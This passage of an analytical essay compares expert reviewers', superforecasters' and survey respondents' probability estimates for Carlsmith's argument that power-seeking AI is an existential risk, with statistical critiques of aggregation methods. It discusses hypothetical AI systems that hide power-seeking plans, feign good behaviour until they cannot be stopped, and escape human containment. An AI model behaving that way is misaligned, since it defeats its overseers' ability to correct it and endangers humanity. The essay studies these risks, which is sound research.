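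Garfinkel concedes that AI systems have to generalise from limited feedback. But he argues that generalisation would have to fail enormously for a system consistently punished for coercion to end up conquering the world. Many possible systems between a helpful assistant and a competent conqueror would make clumsy attempts at conquest, and somebody would notice those. He doesn't find the precedent of human evolution very worrying either, because evolution often rewarded violence, whereas AI developers would almost never reward it. He calls an aeroplane crash a natural failure, unlike a pair of trousers exploding, and it is an open question which of the two an AI that kills everyone resembles.

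Carlsmith agrees with much of this. One of his main reasons for optimism is that trainers could teach systems to dislike bad forms of power-seeking, even if the systems' objectives are otherwise flawed. He worries more about trainers rewarding good behaviour that has bad motives behind it than about their rewarding visibly bad behaviour. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above all else, realise that harming people now would get it shut down, and behave perfectly until nobody could stop it. Each reward for good behaviour would reinforce this plan. He admits this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and says he would feel much better if he knew that such deception would never happen.

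This reply answers the argument from clumsy intermediate attempts, because a deceptive system could work out its strategy without trying it in public. Garfinkel himself says that planning might increase the risk for a similar reason, since people could miss dangerous behaviour that a system tests only in an internal simulation they can't read. The remaining dispute is whether training would give a system the long-range, power-hungry objective in the first place, and in his story Carlsmith mostly assumes that it would. Garfinkel's 15% and Carlsmith's 40% both seem reasonable given that gap, but it is much harder to see how the same considerations could support 0.1%.

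David Wallace, also a philosopher, gave 30% for a different reason. He suspects that anyone who knows how to build APS systems will also understand a lot about their goals and motivations, and he doubts that developers will teach goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers can't build these systems until they gain that understanding, which will also help make the systems safer. His low answers on timelines and alignment difficulty would then reflect one belief, even though they appear in two columns as separate disagreements. Since he wrote this, developers have continued to shape AI systems through training data and feedback, which counts against his suspicion.

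Garfinkel called alignment difficulty "the most important point of disagreement" between himself and Carlsmith. His estimate for that premise is 2.7 times lower than Carlsmith's, a larger ratio than for any of the other five premises. This is the best evidence in the reviews for the common view that misalignment is the premise people disagree about most, but it concerns only two people.

### Could people correct the failures?

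Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. He disagreed mainly about what would follow such failures. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he puts disempowerment at 20% and catastrophe at 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 40% and 95%.

He argues that a misaligned AI would enter a world full of other powerful agents that already keep one another in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, a huge military and aims he considers badly misaligned, yet it hasn't taken over the world. Specialised AI systems could defend computer networks, and governments could stop chip shipments or bomb data centres. He thinks societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology, citing the suspension of a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. He thinks humanity would lose only if one system became overwhelmingly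 powerful very quickly, or if many systems deceived people for years and failed in the same way.

Carlsmith replies that humans compete fiercely with one another and no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no power over their future. Likewise, rivalry among misaligned AI systems would help people only if people could still compete with them. The failures would be widespread even if the systems didn't conspire, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones. He also points out that training uses most of the computing power, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's supply of computer chips.

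Aschenbrenner's argument has a gap, because the chimpanzee example shows that competition among the strong doesn't protect the weak. But the example doesn't show that humans would be the weak party, since they would start with the armies, the factories and the non-agentic AI. Carlsmith regards those advantages as a temporary fix at best. Neither he nor Aschenbrenner has much evidence on how long they would last.

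Aschenbrenner's answer on catastrophe depends partly on his confidence that people can correct AI systems. He reasons that if people can stop an obviously hostile AI, the systems that gain control will mostly be ones people didn't try very hard to stop. His example is a system that maximises economic output and neglects opera. He also thinks an AI might have better values than ours. Carlsmith rejects both ideas. He expects people in these scenarios to want their power back and be unable to get it, and he thinks most objectives that training might produce would have little to do with what humans care about.

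Two details of these answers complicate the comparison between premises. Aschenbrenner accepted 40% on alignment difficulty but added that most of it was for subtle misalignment and very little for long-term deception. His number matches Carlsmith's, but he expects a different kind of misalignment, and this disagreement appears only in his later answers. He also says he mostly counted catastrophic cases when he gave disempowerment 20%. If so, taking another 50% off for catastrophe counts some of the same doubt twice, and his total could be too low by as much as a factor of two.

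Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, also relies on correction but expects it earlier. This reviewer thinks warning shots (early failures small enough to survive but alarming enough to cause a response) will probably prevent any trillion-dollar disaster, and so gave high-impact failures 10%, the lowest answer in the panel. Nearly all of the reviewer's optimism is in that premise, since the same person gave alignment difficulty 80%, the panel's highest answer, and disempowerment 90% if high-impact failures occur.

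Carlsmith explains his doubts about warning shots in his reply to Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a frightening incident would lead to a worldwide moratorium on dangerous systems. The incident would have to alarm governments enough to shut down a profitable and strategically important industry, but come from a system too weak to take power. Carlsmith thinks few systems would fall in that range. Soares makes a similar point, and Kokotajlo adds that there are many ways suitable warnings could fail to come. This seems a good objection to relying on one dramatic event. It is weaker against relying on a long series of small failures that engineers fix as they go, which is closer to the feedback loops Anonymous 1 has in mind.

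Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 both believe that people will notice failures and fix them, but one expects this after a trillion dollars of damage and the other before, so their numbers look like disagreements about different premises. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, suggested adding a separate premise for warning shots. Garfinkel would have preferred to skip the premise about high-impact failures and estimate disempowerment directly, because he couldn't tell whether to picture a financial crash, a pandemic or a war, and some of these would be much worse signs than others. Carlsmith accepted that the premise was ambiguous. The combined share of these two premises, 42% without Thorstad, is therefore more informative than the spread on each.

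### Is Thorstad an outlier or the panel's only strong sceptic?

There is a decent case for setting Thorstad's answers aside, because the reasons in his review don't seem to support a probability as low as 0.1%. If the arguments for instrumental convergence are weak, we should remain unconvinced by them. To reach 0.1%, we also need the premise to be very improbable to begin with, or strong evidence against it. Garfinkel offers some evidence against it and still gives it 15%. A commenter on the published reviews made a weaker objection, laughing at Thorstad's total and recommending calibration training. Another commenter rightly replied that very low probabilities can be reasonable, since everyone should give one to any one of millions of incompatible possibilities.

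On the other hand, some of Thorstad's answers were high. He put timelines at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did, and catastrophe at 98%. His doubts concern incentives, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and his later papers show that at least his doubt about instrumental convergence is a settled position. It would make sense to drop a reviewer for careless answers, but not just for unusual ones, especially when the purpose is to measure disagreement.

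Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers for their known views and recruited others through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good. Few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers, and Carlsmith said that learning how that group would react hadn't been a priority. The presence of one strong sceptic proves that such a view exists, but we can't estimate from a panel chosen this way how common it is in the field.

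It therefore makes sense to leave Thorstad out when comparing people who already give the argument some weight, and to include him when describing the full range of opinion. But even when he is included, the difference between 0.1% and 1% shouldn't decide the ranking. Ranking the premises by interquartile range keeps him in the panel without giving that difference any weight, and disempowerment then comes first.

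We also cannot assume that other strong sceptics would choose the same premise. Anonymous 2, the only other reviewer with an overall estimate below 0.1%, left alignment difficulty blank and gave disempowerment a tiny probability.

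## Where did superforecasters part from the report's author?

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to alignment being difficult, but much lower probabilities to everything that follows deployment. Their figure for disempowerment was an eighth of his.

The project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. After the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed the report individually and gave their probabilities. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. All of them could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith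 (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares the final medians with his own figures. In the table, each gap is the larger figure divided by the smaller.

| Premise | Median working alone, 2022 | Final median, 2023 | Carlsmith | Gap in probability (final) | Gap in odds (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
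| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 65% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% | 8 | 13 |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 29 |
| Overall estimate | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 5 | 5.2 |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 25 times the product of the panel's final medians. The last three premises alone would make his product 49 times higher, but the panel gave higher answers than he did on the first three, including on alignment difficulty, which halves the gap. Disagreement about alignment difficulty therefore brings the two totals closer together, contrary to the common view. An automatic summary posted under Carlsmith's article stated that the panel had rated alignment difficulty lower than he had, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out the error.

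The estimates differ most on disempowerment when compared as a ratio of probabilities, but most on catastrophe when compared as a ratio of odds. Lowering the catastrophe estimate from 95% to 40% cuts the product of the premises' probabilities by a little more than half, but it means going from near certainty to thinking the claim is probably false.

The eightfold gap also depends on the round. When the forecasters worked alone, their median on disempowerment was about a third of Carlsmith's figure. Discussion may have persuaded people to lower their estimates, or the newcomers may have been more sceptical. The medians don't distinguish between these explanations.

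### How much did the superforecasters disagree with one another?

In the first round, the panelists' individual forecasts differed from each other far more than the panel's median differed from Carlsmith's estimates. One AI expert and one generalist both gave alignment difficulty a probability of 100%. On the next premise, high-impact failures, the generalist again answered 100% while the expert answered 0.001%, a 100,000-fold difference.

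Some forecasters answered exactly 0% or 100%, so some of the measures used for the earlier reviewers can't be used here. The next table instead compares the 25th and 75th percentile answers on each premise. The shares of disagreement are calculated from the 19 forecasters who gave an exact answer above zero on all six premises.

| Premise | Middle half of answers | Width | Top of range ÷ bottom | Same, in odds | Share of disagreement | Share without the two lowest totals |
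|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% to 90% | 55 points | 2.6 | 17 | 0% | 1% |
| Incentives | 70% to 95% | 25 points | 1.4 | 8 | −2% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 39% to 70% | 31 points | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3% | 15% |
| High-impact failures | 5% to 50% | 45 points | 10 | 19 | 45% | 41% |
| Disempowerment | 1% to 29% | 28 points | 29 | 41 | 33% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 20% to 98% | 78 points | 4.9 | 196 | 21% | 11% |

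The premise with the most disagreement again depends on the measure, but it is never alignment difficulty, which has the narrowest spread in odds of all six premises. The post-deployment premises account for nearly all of the variation in the forecasters' totals, and for about 85% of it if the two forecasters with the lowest totals are excluded.

The forecasters disagreed widely about timelines, with a quarter of the panel at 35% or below and a quarter at 90% or above, yet this explains almost none of the variation in their overall risk estimates. Those who expected APS systems early were often very doubtful about a later step. One generalist gave 90% for timelines and 0.5% for disempowerment, while another gave 5% and 40%.

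Some of the measured disagreement comes from how people read the questions. One AI expert gave a set of forecasts for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Carlsmith listed a generalist's answer on catastrophe as "<.5% or 5%" because he thought the written review didn't support the 0.01% that the original data gave on several questions.

Two other AI experts seem to have ignored the instruction to assume the earlier premises. One gave 7% to high-impact failures, 5% to disempowerment and 6% to catastrophe, then 5% to the whole scenario. If those were conditional probabilities, the whole scenario would come to less than 0.01%. The answers make much more sense as estimates of each event's overall chance. This expert's probability of disempowerment given high-impact failures would then be about five in seven, among the highest on the panel rather than the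 lowest. The other expert's answers, 40%, 15% and 10% with an overall 15%, show a similar pattern. Removing both experts barely changes the shares, but others on the panel may have ignored the instruction in less obvious ways.

The AI experts and the generalists also had quite different medians:

| Premise | AI experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
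| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |

The experts were more worried about alignment difficulty but less worried about the damage that would follow. The two groups almost agreed on disempowerment, so expertise doesn't explain the wide spread there. Their biggest difference was on catastrophe, where six of the ten experts answered 20% or less. Those six may have thought an AI-run world could still be good, or they may have been estimating the chance that the catastrophe happens at all, as the two experts above apparently were. So I wouldn't read the 20% as an expert judgement about the value of an AI-run future.

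### Why give disempowerment only 5%?

Superforecasters justify low estimates of AI risk partly by the base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases. New technologies have often alarmed people, and none has wiped out humanity. A critic who has discussed AI with several superforecasters says this was the main kind of argument they gave. The critic replies that they chose the wrong set of cases, because AI systems smarter than people are closer to a new species than to another technology.

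The base rate is a good reason to start with a low estimate for the whole scenario, but it is weaker support for a low estimate of disempowerment, which assumes that AI systems are already seeking power against their makers' wishes and have done about a trillion dollars of damage. No earlier technology has done that, so past technologies are little guide to what would happen next. A forecaster who applies the base rate to each premise will also count the same evidence several times.

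Carlsmith gave a better argument for 5% when he explained why he went no higher than 40%. He said that a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the end of human control. Most ways of losing that much would leave governments, armies and industries in place, with a strong motive to respond. Aschenbrenner gave similar reasons for his 20%. These reasons seem to justify an estimate below 40%, but 5% also requires confidence that the response would work against systems that people had already failed to control.

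A forecaster can give this premise a low probability and still expect AI to do serious harm. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event need not involve power-seeking, so the result doesn't contradict the panel's 25% on high-impact failures. It does suggest that superforecasters who expect humanity to keep control still think things could go badly wrong.

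### Do the panel's answers fit together?

The panel's final medians multiply to about 0.2%, but its median overall estimate was 1%. This doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people each think a three-step scenario has a 1% chance, and each puts all their doubt on a different step:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
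|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The medians of the steps multiply to 100%, although all three people think the scenario is very unlikely. Similarly, the medians in the first round multiplied to 0.9%, whereas the median of the individual products was 0.14%. Of the 18 forecasters who gave a number for the whole scenario, 12 gave the product of their own answers or something very close to it.

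In the final round the gap is reversed, with the overall estimate five times higher than the product. Aggregation can produce this too, for example if most people doubt one of two steps but not both. Another possible cause is the multiple-stage fallacy, the downward bias from splitting an argument into many steps, which Garfinkel suspected in his own answers. The superforecasters' questionnaire included an extra question asking whether their product differed from the estimate they would have given directly. The effect can be large. The two experts who seem to have given unconditional answers made direct estimates roughly 700 and 37 times their products.

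Carlsmith's estimate is 25 times the product of the panel's estimates for the individual premises, but only five times the overall risk the panel gave when asked directly. The eightfold gap on disempowerment therefore can't be taken at face value.

The panel's dates are harder to reconcile. It gave the timelines premise 80%, but gave AGI only 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are technically compatible, because the timelines premise only requires that building APS systems is feasible, whereas AGI has to exist and be much more general. He leaves open whether that difference justifies such a large gap. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament were just as sensitive to wording. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, but only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined, roughly, as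 able to replace human labour cheaply.

If AGI would count as an APS system, the panel's answers imply that about half of the futures in which APS systems are feasible have no AGI by 2070. In those futures, the systems seeking power would be less capable, and humans would have a better chance of stopping them. The panel's low estimate for disempowerment could therefore partly reflect its view of how fast AI will advance. Under the six premises, this disagreement about timelines would appear as disagreement about what happens after deployment.

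This matters more now because superforecasters have since brought their dates forward. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and their median year, if it arrives by then, was 2047. Together these imply a probability of roughly 40% by 2047, while the earlier panel gave that probability for 2070. The definitions and the forecasters differ, so the 23-year shift is approximate, but a panel answering the disempowerment question today would probably picture stronger systems.

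The panel also gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The panel's direct estimate of 1% is lower partly because it includes the chance that the systems never arrive. If all of that 1% falls in the 40% of futures with AGI, the risk in those futures is 2.5% by 2070. The remaining 3.5 points would have to come from the 130 extra years and from routes to losing control that the six premises leave out, which seems reasonable. The 0.2% product would imply a risk of only 0.5% by 2070, and the later years and other routes would have to multiply it by about 12. The 6% therefore fits the panel's direct estimate better than its product.

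### Should Carlsmith have moved further?

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little after seeing the results. The arguments in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the superforecasters' numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He was less willing to defer on the catastrophe premise because he regarded it as largely a matter of ethics.

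His other reason was that he already expected many thoughtful people to give lower figures than his. Suppose someone estimates the risk at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that a panel will give a lower figure, and would move to 14% if the panel gave a higher one. To be consistent, this person must move to 9% if the panel's figure is lower, since 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. The less surprising the result, the smaller the change should be. Carlsmith made the same point without numbers, but admitted that he hadn't written down a forecast of the panel's answers beforehand, which matters because results often seem predictable in hindsight.

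His complaint that the reviews offer no new arguments is also weaker than it looks. He grants that much of the disagreement may be about how to weigh considerations everyone already knows, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. If so, their skill would show up in their probability estimates rather than in their written reviews, and the lack of new arguments would be a poor reason to ignore the estimates.

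The case for listening to the panel is that it was an outside check. David Mathers, commenting on the results, thought they deserved more attention because most participants didn't belong to the organisations that treat AI risk as a top priority. People who work on AI risk mostly chose to because they found the arguments convincing, so their agreement is weak evidence. A forecast about disempowerment also depends on politics, regulation and how quickly technology spreads, and no AI specialist has a track record in all of those.

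Critics answer that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that some show little interest in the arguments for AI risk. The forecasters' poor record on AI progress casts serious doubt on the panel's AGI dates. It matters less for the panel's estimate on the timelines premise, which was already higher than Carlsmith's, and it isn't direct evidence about whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar failure. But if the forecasters gave disempowerment 5% because they were imagining weak systems, underestimating AI progress would have lowered that estimate too.

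## What did simulations built on such answers find?

Only one simulation used new answers. In it, the best predictor of whether out-of-control AI was a large or small risk was containment, meaning whether people could stop a misbehaving AI from taking over. This step is close to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. The simulation's headline risk was 1.6%, which depends on an unusual choice of average. Almost all respondents thought the risk was higher, so the figure is a poor summary of their beliefs.

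### How the simulation works

The pseudonymous essayist Froolow (2022) built the simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. It uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when simple estimates suggest there should be many civilisations. Those estimates multiply together one best guess for each of several factors. Sandberg and his colleagues instead let each factor range over the values that researchers had proposed.

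For AI risk, the method goes like this:

1. List everyone's answers to each premise.
2. Draw one answer at random from each list.
3. Multiply the drawn answers to get a total.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Separate the low totals from the high ones, and check which premise's answers differ most between the two groups.

Each total belongs to an imaginary respondent, who might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of containment. Together the totals form a second-order distribution, which shows how common different values of a probability are. It can describe how much people disagree, or how unsure one person is about their own estimate. Froolow's data describe disagreement between people, but the essay treats the totals as possible worlds, some with a low risk of catastrophe and some with a high one.

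### What did the respondents say?

Froolow recruited the 42 respondents through the blog Astral Codex Ten and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The 14 self-described experts include those who called themselves only marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone had already invented AGI.

| Step, assuming the ones above | Everyone | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
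| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI. | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive to deploy. | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage. | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently. | 57.0% | 75.9% |
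| This is an existential catastrophe. | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, which means that Froolow averaged the log-odds and converted the result back to a probability.

The experts thought that a misbehaving AI would escape containment about three times in four. The figure for everyone, including the experts, was 57%, which implies roughly 46% for the other 28 people. On a logarithmic scale, this step accounts for about 62% of the gap between the two totals, 18.7% and 29.6%, so Froolow slightly overstates its role in concluding that it drives almost all of the difference. The step about deliberate misuse accounts for another 23%. Alignment contributes only 8%, because both groups thought it would be hard.

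### Which step separated low totals from high ones?

Froolow ran the simulation 5,000 times and compared the runs with a total risk below 3% to those above 35%. The answers on incentives were much the same in both groups, so learning more about incentives would tell us little about the size of the risk. Alignment was more informative, since answers of 20% or less were common in the low group and almost absent from the high one. The two most informative steps were deliberate misuse and containment. Because the misuse step is about people ordering a catastrophe, containment was the most informative step about AI that is out of control.

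*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is inconsistent about the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Its summary names alignment, but its results section names containment. Another version names containment in the summary but alignment in the conclusion. The results section is the better guide because Froolow makes the comparison there.

A later check also found the most disagreement on containment. At a commenter's suggestion, the essayist dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers on each step. Containment was then the only step where the remaining answers differed by a factor of ten or more. A few extreme respondents therefore can't explain the spread on containment, whereas the reviewers' spread on alignment difficulty came mostly from Thorstad.

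This test is closely related to the share of disagreement. The simulation draws each answer independently, so a high draw on one premise says nothing about the others, and

Cov(ln p_i, ln P) = Var(ln p_i).

A premise's share of the disagreement then depends only on how widely the answers about it vary in ln p. The simulation mostly finds the premise with the largest spread in ln p, and it ignores any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic about several premises.

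### How good is the survey?

The survey can't show whether people disagree more about containment than about timelines, because its chain of premises left out timelines. It did include a separate question about when AGI would arrive. Seven respondents gave dates after 2070, and their risk estimates did not differ significantly from those of the other respondents.

The wording of the fourth step may also have made containment look more important. Under Carlsmith's high-impact-failures premise, AI systems seek power and do great damage. Froolow asked only whether AGI would receive inputs that gave it the *power* to do a lot of damage, and the average answer was 85%. Respondents who thought that such an AI would probably do no harm had to express this doubt in their next answer, on containment. The containment step therefore covers some of what Carlsmith's respondents put under high-impact failures.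 It still concerns what happens after deployment, but its spread isn't directly comparable with that on disempowerment alone.

Froolow admits that the question on alignment was ambiguous and that respondents understood the word differently. This could have widened the spread of answers, if people were answering different questions, or narrowed it, if they chose readings that made the claim seem reasonable. Some respondents also assumed, when estimating each step, that no other disaster would come first, while others allowed for one.

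The respondents came from communities where AI risk is a popular topic. Few people there are likely to dismiss alignment problems altogether, so the survey probably understates the disagreement about these problems among the wider public, or among AI researchers in general. The experts were a self-selected subset of this self-selected group, and Froolow notes that people who find AI frightening are more likely to become experts on it.

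To get usable log-odds, Froolow also changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. He left other answers alone, so someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%. Changing 0% to 1% affects the totals more. If the person who wrote 0% meant one in a thousand, the change makes every total that uses the answer ten times too high.

### What did MTAIR add?

Froolow expected the MTAIR project to replace these numbers with definitive ones, but it never did. Its main product was a software model of the main claims in the debate and how they depend on one another, which could include probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes how the team built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature and talked to experts. The online series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* presented a preliminary version,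 partly to elicit readers' views through their comments.

The team did not ask for probabilities straight away, because two experts who give different dates for "high-level machine intelligence" may have different machines in mind. They first tried a card-sorting method from anthropology. A participant arranges cards bearing terms from AI safety into groups and explains the choices aloud. Participants can add cards or put copies of one card in several groups. The interviewer asks what connects the groups and whether other people would agree. When the team described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and had found no way to summarise the results except through long discussion.

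In 2023 the project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. Users can enter their own six probabilities, compare them with the reviewers' and add broader considerations, such as the poor record of past futurists, weighted as they choose. For each premise, the model fits a bell curve to the log-odds of the reviewers' answers and samples from it, which gives smoother results than sampling the answers directly.

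The fitted curve for timelines was almost flat, so an answer near 10% was about as likely as one near 50% or 90%. Answers on the catastrophe premise clustered near 100%. In percentage points, the reviewers disagreed greatly about timelines and little about catastrophe. In log-odds, however, even a perfectly flat curve has a standard deviation of only 1.8, which is less than the reviewers' spread on alignment difficulty or disempowerment when Thorstad is included. Answers that pile up at both extremes can be further apart in log-odds than answers spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

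When the model multiplied draws from all six curves, half of the products were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%. These are shares of simulated respondents, assembled from the answers of about a dozen people, though the team described them as the shares of experts who would reach such conclusions.

Nobody seems to have asked a new group to estimate all six premises since the superforecaster panel. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components of its own and uses illustrative values, because its authors knew of no expert estimates for them. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a project to build models like MTAIR's automatically from written arguments, which would not add any respondents. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* uses expert judgement, but its nine models cover cyber attacks that people carry out with the help of AI.

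Cost is one likely reason. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants worried that elicitation is expensive and that few experts understand both AI development and the area of risk in question. Some were interested in replacing human experts with language models, but others pointed out that there is little evidence that this works. Language models would also be an odd substitute here, since we want to measure disagreement among people.

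### Why does more spread lower the median but not the mean?

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises, and everyone gives each of them 50%. The product is 25%. Now suppose that half of the answers on each premise are 10% and half are 90%. The average answer is still 50%, but there are four equally likely combinations:

| First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
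| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean is still 25%, but the median has fallen to 9%. One low answer is enough to make the product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. So most combinations fall below the old total, and a few are far above it.

The mean stays the same because of a general rule for two quantities X and Y:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

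where E stands for the mean. Independent draws have a covariance of zero, so the mean of the product is the product of the means however widely the answers vary. In Froolow's survey, multiplying the six ordinary averages gives 9.74%, and the mean of the 5,000 simulated totals was 9.65%. The small difference comes from missing answers and chance.

The median behaves differently because multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms. The average of ln 10% and ln 90% is ln 30%, which is lower than ln 50%. Spreading the answers out around a fixed mean always lowers the average logarithm, and so the geometric mean. With several premises, the logarithm of the total tends towards a bell curve, and the median is then close to the geometric mean. If the curve has a standard deviation of σ,

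median ≈ mean × e^(−σ²/2).

With σ = 2, the median is only about 14% of the mean.

The MTAIR team demonstrated this with Carlsmith's six figures. As they added more spread around each figure, the median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell very slightly. The mean fell at all because they had kept each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.

### Is 1.6% a fair estimate?

Froolow's headline figure is the geometric mean of the odds across the simulated totals. About half of those totals were below 3%, and Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. Froolow argues that averages can mislead, because if the risk is either very low or very high, a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither case.

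This is a reasonable point about planning, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. That probability is the mean of the risks across possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 99%, the overall risk is 50%. In Froolow's results, about 5% of the simulated totals were 50% or higher, and these alone contribute at least 5% × 50% = 2.5% to the risk, more than the headline 1.6%. If we accept the simulation's distribution of possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, about 9.7%.

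The MTAIR team made the same objection and explained why the method works better for the Fermi paradox. There, the goal is to estimate the probability that there are no other civilisations to find. More spread in the factors makes very low numbers of civilisations more common, which changes that probability. With AI risk, the simulated quantity is itself a probability, and someone deciding how much to worry needs its mean.

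The team also pointed out that reversing the argument reverses the effect. If the two steps in the table above are instead things that must go right for humanity to *survive*, the median chance of survival falls from 25% to 9%, so greater uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. Uncertainty alone shouldn't make the world seem safer or more dangerous. Lohn avoids this problem by counting ignorance separately. In his example, an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one, but an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The analyst reduces the two figures to 6% and 24% and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. By Lohn's formula, the probability of catastrophe is still 6/(6 + 24) = 20%.

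In reply to critics, Froolow defended the geometric mean of odds as a way to pool forecasts. There is some evidence for that, but the 18.7% estimate already pools the answers this way for each premise. The simulation multiplies first and pools afterwards, which can give a very different result. Suppose half of the answers on each of two premises are 1% and half are 99%. Pooling each premise gives 50%, and multiplying gives 25%. If we instead multiply every combination and then pool the products, we get 2.6%. The results differ because an answer of 99% raises a premise's pooled odds as strongly as 1% lowers them, but multiplying by 99% barely changes the other answers. Evidence for pooling people's forecasts in odds therefore doesn't justify pooling thousands of artificial combinations of them.

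The claim about low-risk worlds also requires that the differences between respondents match facts we could discover. Two people might both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome is pure chance and the other because they think alignment is either easy or nearly impossible and don't know which. Research could help the second person much more than the first, but the survey recorded the same number for both.

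### What happens when people's answers are mixed?

Mixing different people's answers matters because each real person's answers are correlated across premises. If one person gives 10% to all six premises and another gives 99% to all six, multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because almost all the combinations are mixtures that neither person holds, each with at least one 10% answer.

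Mixing answers from different respondents had a smaller but still large effect in Froolow's survey. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives a mean total risk of about 17%, compared with 9.7% after mixing. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%, and five of those ten gave more than one. Assuming everyone answered all six questions, 24% of the real respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, compared with at least 37% of the imaginary respondents created by mixing.

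The respondents' own products also raise a doubt about the answers. The geometric mean of these products, again taken in odds, was 2.3%, about a tenth of the 23.2% that people gave when asked directly for the overall risk. Froolow considered the answers consistent because the product of the averages, 18.7%, was close to the direct figure. That agreement doesn't hold person by person. At least some respondents must have given the premises probabilities that multiplied to much less than the risk they believed in, as Garfinkel suspected he had done.

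Mixing can also change which premise seems to matter most. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave complete answers, high-impact failures accounted for 17% of the disagreement, behind alignment difficulty and disempowerment at 25% each. Treating the premises as independent, as mixing does, raises high-impact failures to 36%, the largest share, and lowers the other two to about 21% each. The change is largely due to Anonymous 1, whose very high answers on the other two premises offset a very low one on high-impact failures until mixing separates them.

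Froolow acknowledged this sensitivity to correlated answers as a weakness of the method, and calculated the correlations after a commenter raised the issue. The correlations were modest and mostly involved the alignment question, so it is less likely that mixing alone put containment ahead in the survey. The large difference between experts and non-experts on containment doesn't depend on mixing.

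## How much of the gap in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes from timelines?

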